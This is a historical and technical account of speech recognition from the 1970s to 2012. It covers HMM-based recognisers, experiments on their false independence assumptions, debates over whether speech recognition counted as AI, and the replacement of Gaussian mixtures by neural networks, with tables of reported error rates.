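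DRAGON had the structure of an HMM but had learned very little from data. Baker set every state's probability of staying to 0.9, which implies an average duration of ten frames, and gave all routes into a state the same probability. For the sounds, he selected example frames by hand from 50 training sentences and converted a new frame's distance from these examples into a probability with a formula he called arbitrary. DRAGON is therefore a doubtful case if AI requires learning from data, though the recognisers that followed it clearly qualify. Harpy, by contrast, kept the network but dropped the transition probabilities, according to *The Harpy speech recognition system*.

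According to Baker, the IBM system of the time already had a statistical model of the language and statistical rules for pronunciation. He considered the difference between the two systems "more one of emphasis than one of kind". The Saras Institute records in its history of the field that he joined IBM's speech group in 1974 and co-founded the company Dragon Systems in 1982.

By 1988 IBM had an experimental dictation machine called Tangora, named after a record-holding typist. Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1988) explain in *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* that it ran in real time on a personal computer, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. A new user had to read to it for about 20 minutes, and had to pause between words.

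In the same paper, Bahl and colleagues tested whether a recogniser needs the speech sounds that phoneticians use. They considered the phonetic spellings in a dictionary subjective and prone to error, so they replaced them with spellings in an alphabet of 200 very short sound classes, which a program had found by grouping similar frames. Another program spelled each word by searching for the sequence of classes that best explained recordings of several people saying it. When eight new speakers read 50 sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, the average word error rate fell from 3.5% with phonetic spellings to 2.5% with the automatic ones. Both rates were low partly because the speakers paused between words and the researchers had excluded sentences containing words outside the recogniser's vocabulary.

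Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, the subject of his 1988 thesis at Carnegie-Mellon, required neither pauses between words nor a training session for each user. Lee tested it on Resource Management, an artificial task defined by the US defence research agency, by then called DARPA, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The US standards institute NIST published the results of such tests, so different laboratories could compare their systems directly. Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, write that Lee's work was perhaps a key turning point, because he explained clearly how to train an HMM system and then showed how a series of variations performed.

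In 1991, Juang and Rabiner reported that several HMM systems recognised 96% of the words on tasks of this size. The systems could handle any speaker, without pauses between words, as long as the sentences followed a restrictive grammar. ARPA had set roughly this kind of task in 1971. Juang and Rabiner added that no system could reliably recognise unconstrained conversation. According to Young, recognisers had reached reasonable accuracy on unrestricted dictation by the mid-1990s, but conversation remained much harder. Wegmann and Gillick cite a 1997 survey that put the error rate on recorded telephone conversations at around 40% for machines and 4% for people.

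### The false assumptions

HMMs make recognition manageable with assumptions about speech that their users always knew were false. For example, if a state has a 0.6 probability of repeating at each frame, its most likely duration is one frame, and each longer duration is less likely than the one before. Spoken vowels don't follow this pattern, but the mismatch turned out to matter little. Young notes that the transition probabilities have hardly any effect on accuracy because the output densities dominate the score.

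Pronunciation caused more trouble. A model that builds words from the sounds listed in a dictionary works for careful speech but can fail on casual forms such as "gonna" for "going to". Adding these forms to the dictionary helps less than one might expect, because each extra pronunciation makes a word easier to confuse with others.

The most serious assumption is that frames are independent once we know the state. This means that if we know a frame comes from the middle of an *ay*, the frame before it doesn't help us predict what it will sound like. In reality, neighbouring frames are very similar, and they even overlap, since a frame typically covers 25 milliseconds and the next one starts only 10 milliseconds later.

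The recogniser therefore counts the same evidence several times. Suppose a speaker's *ay* sounds slightly off, so that each frame fits a wrong vowel twice as well as the right one. The model multiplies these ratios over ten frames and gets odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the wrong vowel. But the ten frames are nearly copies of one another, so the true odds may be closer to 2 to 1. This is largely why recognisers give the language score extra weight, which partly offsets the overconfident acoustic score.

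### Measuring the damage

Wegmann and Gillick, researchers at the speech company Nuance, wanted to know which of the false assumptions caused the errors. They trained a deliberately simple recogniser on 66 hours of people reading sentences from the Wall Street Journal. It had 1,500 distinct states, a single Gaussian for each, and a language model based on pairs of words. Its error rate was about 18% on 578 test sentences from 18 other speakers, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

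They then created artificial test data that fit the model's assumptions. For each test sentence, a program used the HMM to generate a sequence of states and drew each frame at random from the Gaussian of its state. The recogniser's error rate on this data was 0.2%, or 16 errors in the whole test. It could therefore tell the states apart well enough, and its errors on real speech had to come from differences between real speech and the model.

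That difference might have been the shape of the densities, since real features do not follow a bell curve. To test this, Wegmann and Gillick used a statistical method called resampling. They worked out which state each frame in the recordings belonged to and grouped the frames by state. They then built new test sentences by drawing each frame at random from the right group. The new sentences consisted of real frames, with all their irregularities, but each frame was now independent of its neighbours. The error rate was only 0.5%, so the wrong shape of the densities could explain very little of the 18%. This left the dependence between frames as the most likely cause.

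The central experiment mixed real and resampled frames. It divided each test sentence into stretches where the state stayed the same, averaging 3.4 frames, and changed the frames within each stretch in different ways.

| Frames in each stretch | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| All real, in the original order | 17.7% |
| First real frame, repeated | 23.8% |
| All resampled | 0.6% |
| First resampled frame, repeated | 4.4% |
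| First frame real, the rest resampled | 5.7% |
| First frame real, then one resampled frame repeated | 9.4% |

When the frames were independent, using all of them instead of repeating the first one reduced the error rate from 4.4% to 0.6%, a drop of 86%. With real frames the drop was only 26%, from 23.8% to 17.7%, although the number of different frames rose just as much. The later frames in a real stretch evidently add little information to the first one. The dependence between frames also extends beyond a single state. Putting one real frame back into each stretch of resampled ones changed less than a third of all frames but raised the error rate from 0.6% to 5.7%, even though these real frames were several frames apart.

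The resampled sentences mixed frames from many speakers, which might have made them unnaturally easy to recognize. When Wegmann and Gillick drew only from the same speaker's frames, the error rate rose to 2.0%, still far below 18%. They suspect it rose partly because each container now held so few frames that the same ones kept recurring.

The fall from 18% to 0.5%, however, does not show how much a better model could improve recognition, because resampling changes the speech as well as how the recogniser scores it. Ten frames from ten different recordings of a vowel contain much more evidence than ten consecutive frames of one recording. A model that allowed for the dependence between consecutive frames would no longer count the same evidence ten times, but it would still have evidence from only one recording.

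Wegmann and Gillick also came across a likely reason why discriminative training, a popular method, worked. Baum–Welch training makes the training recordings as probable as possible, and if the model were correct, no other method could do better with enough data. Because the model is false, many developers switched to discriminative training, which adjusts the parameters so that the right sentence scores higher than the alternatives. It reduced the error rate on the real test sentences from 18% to 12%. The researchers were astonished that it also helped on artificial data the model itself had generated, where there should have been nothing to correct.

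This happened because they had mistakenly left the language weight at 16, their usual value for this task, although the correct weight is 1 for data that fit the model. With the wrong weight, the error rate on the artificial data was 2.0%, and discriminative training reduced it to 0.7% through many small changes that together strengthened the acoustic scores. With the correct weight, the error rate was 0.2% from the start, and the training changed nothing. Wegmann and Gillick suspect that on real speech the method likewise compensates for overcounted evidence, sound by sound, without removing the false assumption that causes the overcounting.

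Better densities, with ten Gaussians per state instead of one, also reduced the error rate on real speech from 18% to 12%, and a larger system with more detailed triphones reduced it to below 6%. Both systems still treated frames as independent, so a developer could remove two thirds of the errors without changing the assumption that the experiments had identified as the main problem. Wegmann and Gillick believed that dependence between frames accounted for most of the remaining errors, but they had run their resampling experiments only with the simple recogniser.

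## 1985–2010: how speech recognition came to be treated as something other than AI

Hidden Markov models spread through speech research in the second half of the 1980s, and by the early 1990s specialists were using "artificial intelligence" as the name of a rival method. Rabiner and Juang (1993), in *Fundamentals of speech recognition*, listed an "artificial intelligence approach" beside a "pattern recognition approach" and an older "acoustic-phonetic" one. Other authors repeated the list for decades. Anusuya and Katti (2010), in *Speech Recognition by Machine*, describe the three roughly like this:

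- An acoustic-phonetic recogniser cuts the sound into stable stretches, gives each stretch one or more phonetic labels, and looks for words that fit the labels.
- A pattern recogniser learns a pattern for each sound or word from labelled recordings and then finds the pattern that best matches new speech. The pattern can be a stored example or a statistical model, so HMMs belong here.
- The AI approach, which they also call knowledge-based, combines ideas from the other two and adds explicit expertise. Specialists study spectrograms, which are pictures of sound energy by time and frequency, and write rules for telling sounds apart. Such a rule might label a short silence followed by a burst of high-frequency noise as a *t*.

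*Speech based Password Protected Cyber Applications* (2013) describes the AI approach as an attempt to mechanise how a person uses intelligence to analyse and identify a sound.

Speech recognition had been a topic within AI in the 1970s, but Anusuya and Katti's scheme treats AI as one approach to speech recognition, and a less successful one than pattern matching, which they call the predominant method. Their AI category was also much narrower than the field of AI. Harpy, which AI researchers had counted among their successes, would fall largely under pattern recognition because it compared sounds with stored templates.

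Authors also disagreed about where to put neural networks. Anusuya and Katti list them under pattern recognition, while the 2013 paper and *A Comparative Study of ASR Implementations in Resource-Constrained Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) put them under AI. Yet all three describe the AI approach as a hybrid of the other two approaches. The scheme is good evidence that specialists separated AI from the statistical mainstream, but it does not reliably identify which programs were AI.

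### Why IBM set human listening aside

Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that when IBM's speech group started in 1972, only four of its members knew anything about speech. Management assumed the group would need linguists and lent it three. But Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written their doctoral theses on information theory, and they treated recognition as that field's basic problem, the noisy channel. The speaker's words are the message, the sound is a distorted version of it, and the receiver works out which words were most probably sent. This method works the same way whether or not the receiver resembles a human listener.

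Human knowledge was also of little use in the group's first task. Volunteers read out sentences generated at random by a small artificial grammar, such as "Each distant town disturbed the telephone during the purpose." Nobody could guess the next word of such a sentence from its topic, whereas ARPA's contractors had chosen tasks in which knowledge of the subject would help. Around 1978, IBM's group moved on to real office correspondence and needed a model of ordinary English. One of the linguists, Stan Petrick, had promised to "just make a little grammar", but never did. The group instead used trigrams, as the computer designer John Cocke had suggested.

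IBM had a commercial motive as well. According to Jelinek, the company worried that computers would become powerful enough for every customer's needs and that its business would dry up. Somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a lot of computing power. Xiaochang Li makes this motive central to her history of the subject, *Divination Engines*. According to Green's (2026) review, Li argues that IBM's interests made a "brute-force" approach "thinkable and desirable in the first place", and that IBM adopted data-hungry methods before it had the data to feed them. This helps to explain why IBM paid for such expensive research, but it can't be the whole explanation, because James Baker arrived at nearly the same method at Carnegie-Mellon, a university that didn't sell computers.

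### The remark about firing linguists

The group's reputation rests largely on a joke whose wording is uncertain. In the popular version, Jelinek said, "Every time I fire a linguist the performance of the recognizer improves." *Very sad news* (2010), a blog post written when he died, contrasts this with the milder version in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up." According to Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek*, the milder wording is Jelinek's own recollection. He dated it to a talk he gave in December 1988 at a workshop on evaluating language-processing systems, but the workshop's published report does not contain it. The blog post also says that Jelinek more or less denied in his 2009 award speech that any such thing had happened, but the printed text of the speech doesn't mention the remark.

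The milder version fits the history better. IBM's three linguists were on temporary loan and went back to their old department in the 1970s, and Jelinek mentions no dismissals. He had once wanted to become a linguist, after sitting in on Noam Chomsky's lectures at MIT in 1961. In 1987, his group paid Lancaster University for a large collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure, because its members felt "sure" that grammar would work better than trigrams. They wanted ordinary native speakers to do the marking, not linguists, and expected the mistakes to cancel out. So the group wanted facts about language, as long as a program could extract them from data without anyone writing them as rules. Jelinek answered his critics with a lecture that he published as *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (2005).

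Some of his younger colleagues went further. Magerman wrote his thesis, *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (1994), with the IBM group's help. He had hoped to show that parsing, the task of finding a sentence's grammatical structure, could be done without linguists. His statistical parser scored 78% on a common measure, against 69% for a grammar that a specialist had spent most of a decade refining. However, only about 35% of the parser's analyses exactly matched the human ones. Magerman concluded that linguists were crucial after all, because they were best able to identify the clues a statistical model should use.

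Both men also tell the history of the ARPA programme in a way that favours their own side. Magerman calls it "an exercise in ad-hoc engineering" and dismisses Harpy as brute force. Jelinek writes that DRAGON was clearly the best of the programme's recognisers, although it was not in the final comparison. He also says the contractors worked on Resource Management, a task DARPA defined only in the 1980s. Their accounts are better evidence of how the statistical camp saw itself than of what its rivals achieved.

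### How AI researchers saw the statistical camp

The distance between AI and speech recognition was mutual. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary, Liberman recalls that AI researchers used to regard intelligence as applied logic and tried to model everything from perception to conversation as theorem proving. In the late 1970s, he suggested to Ken Church, then a student at MIT, that a grammar of English sound sequences would work better with probabilities. Church replied with a maxim from one of his professors in the AI laboratory: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Church later became a leading advocate of statistical methods. According to Brown University (2011), Eugene Charniak, who also came to computational linguistics from AI, said that he and many others had followed a "false track" in believing that its mathematics had to be logical and symbolic.

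The hostility was strongest when IBM applied its speech methods to translation. In 1988, the group submitted its first results to Coling, the main international conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer rejected the paper, commenting that "the crude force of computers is not science". In *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, Ney (2012) described the translation project as standing "in opposition to linguistics and artificial intelligence".

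Li attributes the fact that speech had caused less trouble than translation to what she calls the "alibi of acoustics". Researchers could accept a recogniser that used no linguistics because they regarded processing sound as engineering, separate from understanding language. They could not regard translation this way. If Li is right, statistical recognition won acceptance partly because people did not think of it as a step towards machine intelligence.

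### DARPA's shared tests

In 1986, Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA and made competing laboratories work on the same task. Each received the same training recordings, and software scored their results by the same measure, so a laboratory could no longer impress its sponsors with one good demonstration. Liberman sees this as an answer to Pierce's 1969 complaint that work on speech recognition had been an experience rather than an experiment. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten, but the tests made it easier for newcomers to join, and the steady improvements gave DARPA a reason to keep funding the work.

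Under such a test, a laboratory gained nothing from a phonetician's explanation of why people say "gonna" unless its error rate fell. Huckvale (1996), in *Learning from the experience of building automatic speech recognition systems*, describes the resulting difference in values. Linguists want a theory to be elegant and psychologically realistic, while for engineers performance is "the only important measure of success". HMMs suited engineers, but Anusuya and Katti note that they give little insight into the recognition process, which makes their errors hard to analyse. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, a designer could read the hypotheses on the blackboard and see where the system had gone wrong.

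Li goes further and argues that statistical methods won in language processing more because they "could be tested most effectively" than because they were the most effective. The argument has some merit, because a program can retrain and retest a statistical model overnight, while hand-written rules have to be revised by a person. Harpy had already benefited from being easy to test. But rule-based systems could still take part in the shared tests. The tests just gave no credit for working the way people do, which had been one of the attractions of the AI approach.

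### Sayings about the AI effect

Speech recognition has become a common example of the AI effect, the alleged habit of no longer calling something AI once machines do it well. In 2004, the historian Pamela McCorduck described the effect as an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. The idea was already familiar by then, since a 1999 MIT thesis was titled *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

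Three well-known remarks give different reasons why people stop calling a technology AI. People usually credit John McCarthy with "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", but the line became widely known through tributes after his death in 2011, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in earlier decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that people dismiss a piece of intelligence as mere computation once they understand it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that software is no longer called AI once it becomes useful and common enough.

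McCarthy's version fits speech recognition badly, because specialists separated it from AI while it still worked poorly. Lippmann (1997) found in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clearly read speech recorded in quiet conditions. Brooks's version fits a little better, but HMMs had never seemed mysterious to the people who built recognisers with them. Juang and Rabiner attributed the popularity of HMMs to their precise mathematics and ready-made training algorithms.

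Bostrom's version applies mainly to products, which came late. In 1997, James Baker's company Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking, which let people dictate to a personal computer without pausing between words, and IBM followed with ViaVoice the same year. Rabiner and Juang had published their list four years earlier. Everyday use may have helped people forget that dictation had once been a goal of AI, but it cannot explain why specialists had already separated speech recognition from AI.

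### Why companies avoided the words

Companies had their own reasons to avoid the term. The market for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s. Companies had sold these programs as AI with great promises, and funding and reputations suffered across the field. John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* in 2005 that, at the low point, some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as wild-eyed dreamers.

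The entrepreneur Alex Castro told *The Economist* in 2007 that the term "voice recognition" put investors off because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of systems that had failed to live up to their promises. This is almost the reverse of the AI effect, since the label fell out of favour because of AI's failures rather than its successes. Companies that avoided both terms in these years were protecting their chances of investment, so we can learn little from their choice of name about how their software worked or what their engineers thought about the nature of intelligence.

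### Where speech recognition stayed in AI

Outside the speech laboratories, many people never stopped classifying speech recognition as AI. In 1994, the Association for Computing Machinery gave the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, to Raj Reddy and Edward Feigenbaum for "pioneering the design and construction of large scale artificial intelligence systems". Reddy had led the Carnegie-Mellon group that built the speech recognition systems Hearsay-II and Harpy in the 1970s, and Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems. The award shows that computer scientists still counted the speech systems of that decade as AI, but not whether they also counted the statistical recognisers that replaced them.

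Speech engineers regarded the rise of hidden Markov models as a victory over the AI approach, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig saw it as progress within AI. Their *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the field's leading textbook, used it as an example of how AI was becoming more rigorous, with firm mathematics and training on real data.

The Association for Computing Machinery's 1998 scheme for classifying computing research still put speech recognition under natural language processing, which was itself part of artificial intelligence. Pattern recognition was a separate branch. Prentice Hall was less consistent, putting Rabiner and Juang's book in its signal processing series and Jurafsky and Martin's in its artificial intelligence series, although both taught speech recognition with HMMs.

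The claim that speech recognition stopped being AI is therefore too broad. Speech engineers had largely left the field of AI, but AI researchers continued to include their work in it, so whether speech recognition still counted under a field-based definition depends on which group's view one uses. Its status had not changed under a task-based definition.

### Moved goalposts, a different method or an easier task

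Specialists separated speech recognition from AI when recognisers were still far worse than people, and in 2009 Jelinek still considered the problem very far from solved. The AI label then returned as the technology improved. Tech Brew (2025) calls speech recognition a "subfield of AI" while observing that users now take it somewhat for granted. This sequence counts against the explanation that the separation happened because people demand more of machines each time they succeed. If that were the reason, speech recognition should have kept the label while it performed poorly and lost it as it improved.

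A better explanation for the 1980s is that the statistical method was not AI by the standards of the time. Many AI researchers expected intelligence to consist of reasoning with symbols, and some thought counting was a mistake. Jelinek's group saw itself as applying information theory. Even then, not everyone shared this standard. DRAGON came out of a university that was central to AI, and Harpy fit Allen Newell's view of intelligence as search. By 1995, when Russell and Norvig were teaching HMMs as AI, this explanation no longer held for the field as a whole. After that, habit, separate journals and departments, and the poor reputation of the name "AI" probably did more to keep speech recognition and AI separate.

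Speech recognition may also have needed less intelligence than people had expected. Bailey makes this argument about chess in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*. People use many general abilities to play chess, so they assumed that a machine would need all of them, until IBM's Deep Blue won without being able to do anything else. On this view, people kept the same standard for intelligence, and Deep Blue's success corrected their mistaken prediction about what chess required.

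Pierce had predicted in his 1969 letter that recognising general speech would require something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. The dictation programs of 1997 had nothing close to either, yet they typed what people dictated well enough to sell. But recognisers of that period still did badly on conversation, so the success of dictation does not show that general speech can be recognised without such intelligence and knowledge.

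Some researchers still thought that speech recognition would take more than statistical models. In *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning* (1991), Zue argued that progress would depend on understanding how people communicate through speech. In *Should recognizers have ears?* (1998), Hermansky reported renewed interest in building knowledge of human hearing into recognisers.

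## 1987–2012: neural networks replace the Gaussian mixtures

Speech researchers tried neural networks twice. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the networks did well in small tests, but Gaussian mixtures remained the standard way to score frames of sound. Between 2009 and 2012, much larger networks of a similar design beat the Gaussian mixtures on one large task after another. Both times, the researchers who built complete recognisers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with networks and kept nearly everything else.

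### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs *y* of the layer below by its connection strengths, or weights, *w*. It adds up the results and a constant *b*, then squeezes the total *x* into the range from 0 to 1:

x = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The input is the list of features that describes the sound, and the last layer has one unit for each possible answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Without the squeezing step, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

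The last layer usually turns its totals into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the outputs add up to 1. If the totals for *b*, *d* and *g* are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Suppose the speaker actually said *d*. The training program works backwards from the last layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, a method called backpropagation. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, which here raises the output for *d* and lowers the other two. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. Developers often stop training when results on a separate set of recordings no longer improve.

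### The time-delay network

Such a network has difficulty with variations in timing. A *d* may begin a few hundredths of a second earlier or later than expected, and a network with separate weights for every frame would have to learn the sound again for each position. Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1987) proposed using the same weights at every position in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, an internal report from the Japanese laboratory ATR. Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989) published the work under the same title.

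Their network received 15 frames, or 150 milliseconds of sound, with 16 numbers per frame. Each of the eight units in the first hidden layer covered three frames at a time and reused its 48 weights at every position along the recording. Three units in the second hidden layer did the same with five steps of the first layer's output, and the last layer added up the evidence over time. The network could therefore detect a pattern wherever it occurred. It still identified a *d* correctly after the researchers shifted the recording by 30 milliseconds in either direction.

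They tested it on *b*, *d* and *g* in Japanese words spoken by three professional announcers, with a separate network for each speaker. It identified 98.5% of about 1,900 test sounds, compared with 93.7% for the best HMM their laboratory had developed. When they inspected the weights, they found units that responded to a rising or falling resonance of the vocal tract, and another that marked the start of the vowel. The network had learned these cues from about 800 examples. Phoneticians already knew them, and adherents of the "AI approach" had tried to write such knowledge down as rules.

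The test was much easier than transcription because there were only three possible answers and people had marked the position of every consonant by hand. The two methods also used different features, and Waibel and colleagues warned that they could not say how much this contributed to the difference in results. Training the neural network took several days on a supercomputer with four processors, whereas the HMM needed about an hour on an ordinary machine of the time. *Parallelism, Hierarchy, Scaling in Time-Delay Neural Networks for Spotting Phonemes and CV-Syllables* (Sawai, Waibel and colleagues, 1989) showed how to extend the design to all the sounds of Japanese, as a step towards continuous speech.

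Waibel and colleagues introduced neural networks as "connectionist models of intelligence" and listed speech among the cognitive tasks that suited them. But in a footnote they warned against reading too much into the name, since nobody could claim that such networks simulated the brain's complexity.

### From the network's output to a score for the HMM

A network that can tell three consonants apart cannot transcribe a sentence. Bourlard and Morgan, in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, point out that the number of possible word sequences is generally infinite, so a network cannot have an output for each. They also knew of no principled way for a network to turn a sequence of frames into a sequence of speech sounds. HMMs already handled sequences well, so Bourlard and Morgan kept the HMM and used a network only to score how well each frame fits each state, which had been the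 GMM's job. This combination is called a hybrid recogniser.

The outputs of such a network are estimates of probabilities. Suppose that 60% of the training frames with a certain sound belong to state A. The training program sets the target for A to 1 for those frames and to 0 for the other 40%. If the network's output for A is *g*, the average squared error is

0.6 × (1 − g)² + 0.4 × g²

This is smallest when *g* is 0.6, so a network that minimises its error will output the probability of the state given the sound. Bourlard and Morgan prove this in general, assuming that the network is large enough and that training reaches the lowest possible error. Real training stops short of that, but they report that networks trained on a lot of speech still give outputs close to the true probabilities.

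An HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × P(sound) / P(state)

As in the formula for choosing words, P(sound) is the same for every candidate and drops out. The recogniser therefore divides the network's output by P(state), the share of training frames that belong to that state. Here is an example with two states:

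| | Network's output, P(state given sound) | Share of training frames, P(state) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0 |
| State B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 |

The network's probability for state A is 1.5 times its probability for state B, but A's score is 3.5 times B's. A score of 2.0 means this sound is twice as common in state A as in speech generally. State B gets a low score because its probability of 0.4 is well below its usual share of 0.7.

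The division can also reverse the order. If the outputs were 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, the scores would be 1.33 and 0.86, and A would still have the higher score. The recogniser's dictionary and language model already allow for how common each sound is, so without the division, common sounds would get that advantage twice. The division matters most when one state is far more frequent than the others, for instance when the training recordings contain many frames of silence.

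To train the network, developers needed to know which state each training frame belonged to. They gave an existing recogniser the correct transcript and used the Viterbi algorithm to find the best match between frames and states. That recogniser normally used Gaussian mixtures, so the network depended on the older method for its training labels.

### What the first hybrids achieved

*Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (Renals, Morgan and colleagues, 1994) describes adding a neural network to Decipher, a recogniser from the research institute SRI. The network received nine frames at a time and had one hidden layer of about 1,000 units and 69 outputs, one for each basic speech sound. Another paper on the project, *Combining Neural Networks and Hidden Markov Models*, states that "No changes are made in the topology of the HMM system", where "topology" means the HMM's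 states and the permitted moves between them.

The researchers tested it on Resource Management, DARPA's task with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The table shows word error rates on three sets of 300 sentences. "With context" means the recogniser had separate models for a sound depending on the sounds next to it.

| Frame scorer | February 1991 | September 1992, first set | September 1992, second set |
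|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, without context | 11.0% | – | – |
| Neural network, without context | 5.8% | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, with context | 3.8% | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| Network and Gaussian mixtures with context, combined | 3.2% | 7.7% | 5.7% |

When neither system took context into account, the network made about half as many errors as the Gaussian system. But the full Gaussian system, with more than 3,000 models of sounds in context, was still better on all three sets, using 35 times as many parameters as the network. Combining the two worked best, so they must have made partly different mistakes.

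Researchers soon gave the networks context as well. *Context Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation* reports that this reduced word errors by an average of 28% compared with the earlier hybrid. That reduction would make the network in the table about as accurate as the full Gaussian system.

Tony Robinson at Cambridge used recurrent networks, in which the hidden units also receive their own outputs from the previous frame. A recurrent network can therefore, in principle, carry information forward from any earlier point in the recording, whereas an ordinary network receives only a fixed window of frames. The training program treats each time step as another layer and applies backpropagation to the whole stack. Renals and colleagues wrote that Robinson had used such networks "to great effect", and his recognisers could handle large-vocabulary continuous speech from any speaker.

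### Why Gaussian mixtures stayed ahead

The networks were therefore competitive by the mid-1990s, yet most developers kept their Gaussian mixtures for about another fifteen years, partly because training a network took so much computing power. Renals and colleagues needed one to two days to train theirs on only about four hours of speech, using a purpose-built machine with 16 signal processors. Their ordinary workstations, which were about a hundred times slower at the main calculations, would have taken months.

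Growing collections of recordings made the problem worse, because developers could use the extra data more easily with Gaussian mixtures than with neural networks. In Baum–Welch training, each computer in a cluster can process its own share of the recordings, and the program combines the fractional counts at the end. Backpropagation is much harder to divide among computers because it adjusts the weights after every frame or small batch of frames.

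GMM developers also had better tools, after years of work on discriminative training and on adapting recognisers to individual speakers. One common adaptation technique uses a short sample of a speaker's voice to shift the means of many Gaussians together. A neural network has no separate set of means for each sound, so this technique does not carry over directly. A laboratory that switched would have given up much of this work for a modest gain at best.

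Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) give a similar explanation in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. They write that networks with a single hidden layer did not perform well enough to seriously challenge GMMs, and that neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and a lot of data. In practice, developers in those years mainly used networks to compute extra features, which they then passed to a GMM.

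### Deep networks on TIMIT, 2009

The second attempt began at the University of Toronto, where Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton built networks with many hidden layers, known as deep neural networks. Such networks were difficult to train from random starting weights, so the researchers first trained each layer separately, without telling it anything about speech sounds. This stage is called pretraining. For each layer, it works roughly like this:

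1. The program feeds in a window of frames and switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the unit's weights.
2. It uses the same weights in reverse to reconstruct the frames from the hidden units.
3. It calculates the hidden units again, this time from the reconstruction.
4. It strengthens each connection whose two ends were active together for the real frames, and weakens it if they were active together for the reconstruction.
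5. Once the layer reconstructs the data well, its outputs become the data for the next layer.

The change in a weight in step 4 is proportional to the difference between two averages, where *v* is the input unit and *h* the hidden unit:

change in w ∝ average of v × h (real frames) − average of v × h (reconstruction)

The researchers then added an output layer and trained the whole network with backpropagation.

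They tested the networks on TIMIT, a small collection of read American English sentences. The task was to write down the speech sounds rather than the words. Hinton and colleagues list the error rates of various methods on its 192 core test sentences, including these:

| Method | Error rate for speech sounds |
|---|---|
| HMM with sounds in context | 27.3% |
| Recurrent network | 26.1% |
| Deep network, six layers, random starting weights | 23.4% |
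| Deep network, six layers, pretrained | 22.4% |
| GMM system with context and discriminative training | 21.7% |
| Deep network, eight layers, pretrained, simpler features | 20.7% |

The deep network beat the best GMM system by only one percentage point, and only when it used simpler features, the energies in each frequency band. The usual features had gone through an extra processing step that made them roughly independent of one another, which suited Gaussians with a separate variance for each feature. Hinton and colleagues warn that improvements on TIMIT do not always carry over to larger tasks, so the result was mainly a reason to try deep networks on harder speech.

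### Voice search and Switchboard

The first success with a large vocabulary came on recordings from Microsoft's Bing voice search, which contained background noise, music and many accents. A network with five hidden layers, trained on only 24 hours of speech, got 69.6% of the sentences completely right, compared with 63.8% for a strong GMM system. The GMM system had grouped similar states of sounds in context, and the network had one output for each of the 761 groups. This was crucial, as networks with outputs only for the basic sounds did clearly worse.

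In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu applied the same method to Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. They trained a network with 9,304 outputs on 309 hours of speech. With the same three-word language model, the word error rate on one test set fell from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5% with the network, a reduction of about a third.

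Hinton and colleagues reprint results that show where the improvement came from:

| Frame scorer | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GMM, 309 hours of training speech | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| The same with five neighbouring frames on each side | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers instead of one | 45.1 | 19.6% |
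| Training frames matched to states again | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| Two thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 | 18.5% |
| GMM, 2,000 hours of training speech, adapted to speakers | 102.4 | 18.6% |

The shallow network did worse than the GMM when it was given only one frame at a time. Adding neighbouring frames reduced the error rate by 3.7 points, and adding layers reduced it by another 6.1. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the gain from the extra layers did not come from a bigger network. The benefit from neighbouring frames fits Wegmann and Gillick's experiments, which had traced most of a simple recogniser's errors to the dependence between frames. But the network only reduces this problem, because the HMM still multiplies the frame scores as if they were independent.

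The last row shows the new method's value most clearly. A GMM system needed about six and a half times as much training speech to match the network's result on this test set. It also adapted to each speaker and went through the recordings several times, while the network system did neither. On a second test set, the network did slightly better than this larger system, with an error rate of 16.1% against 17.1%.

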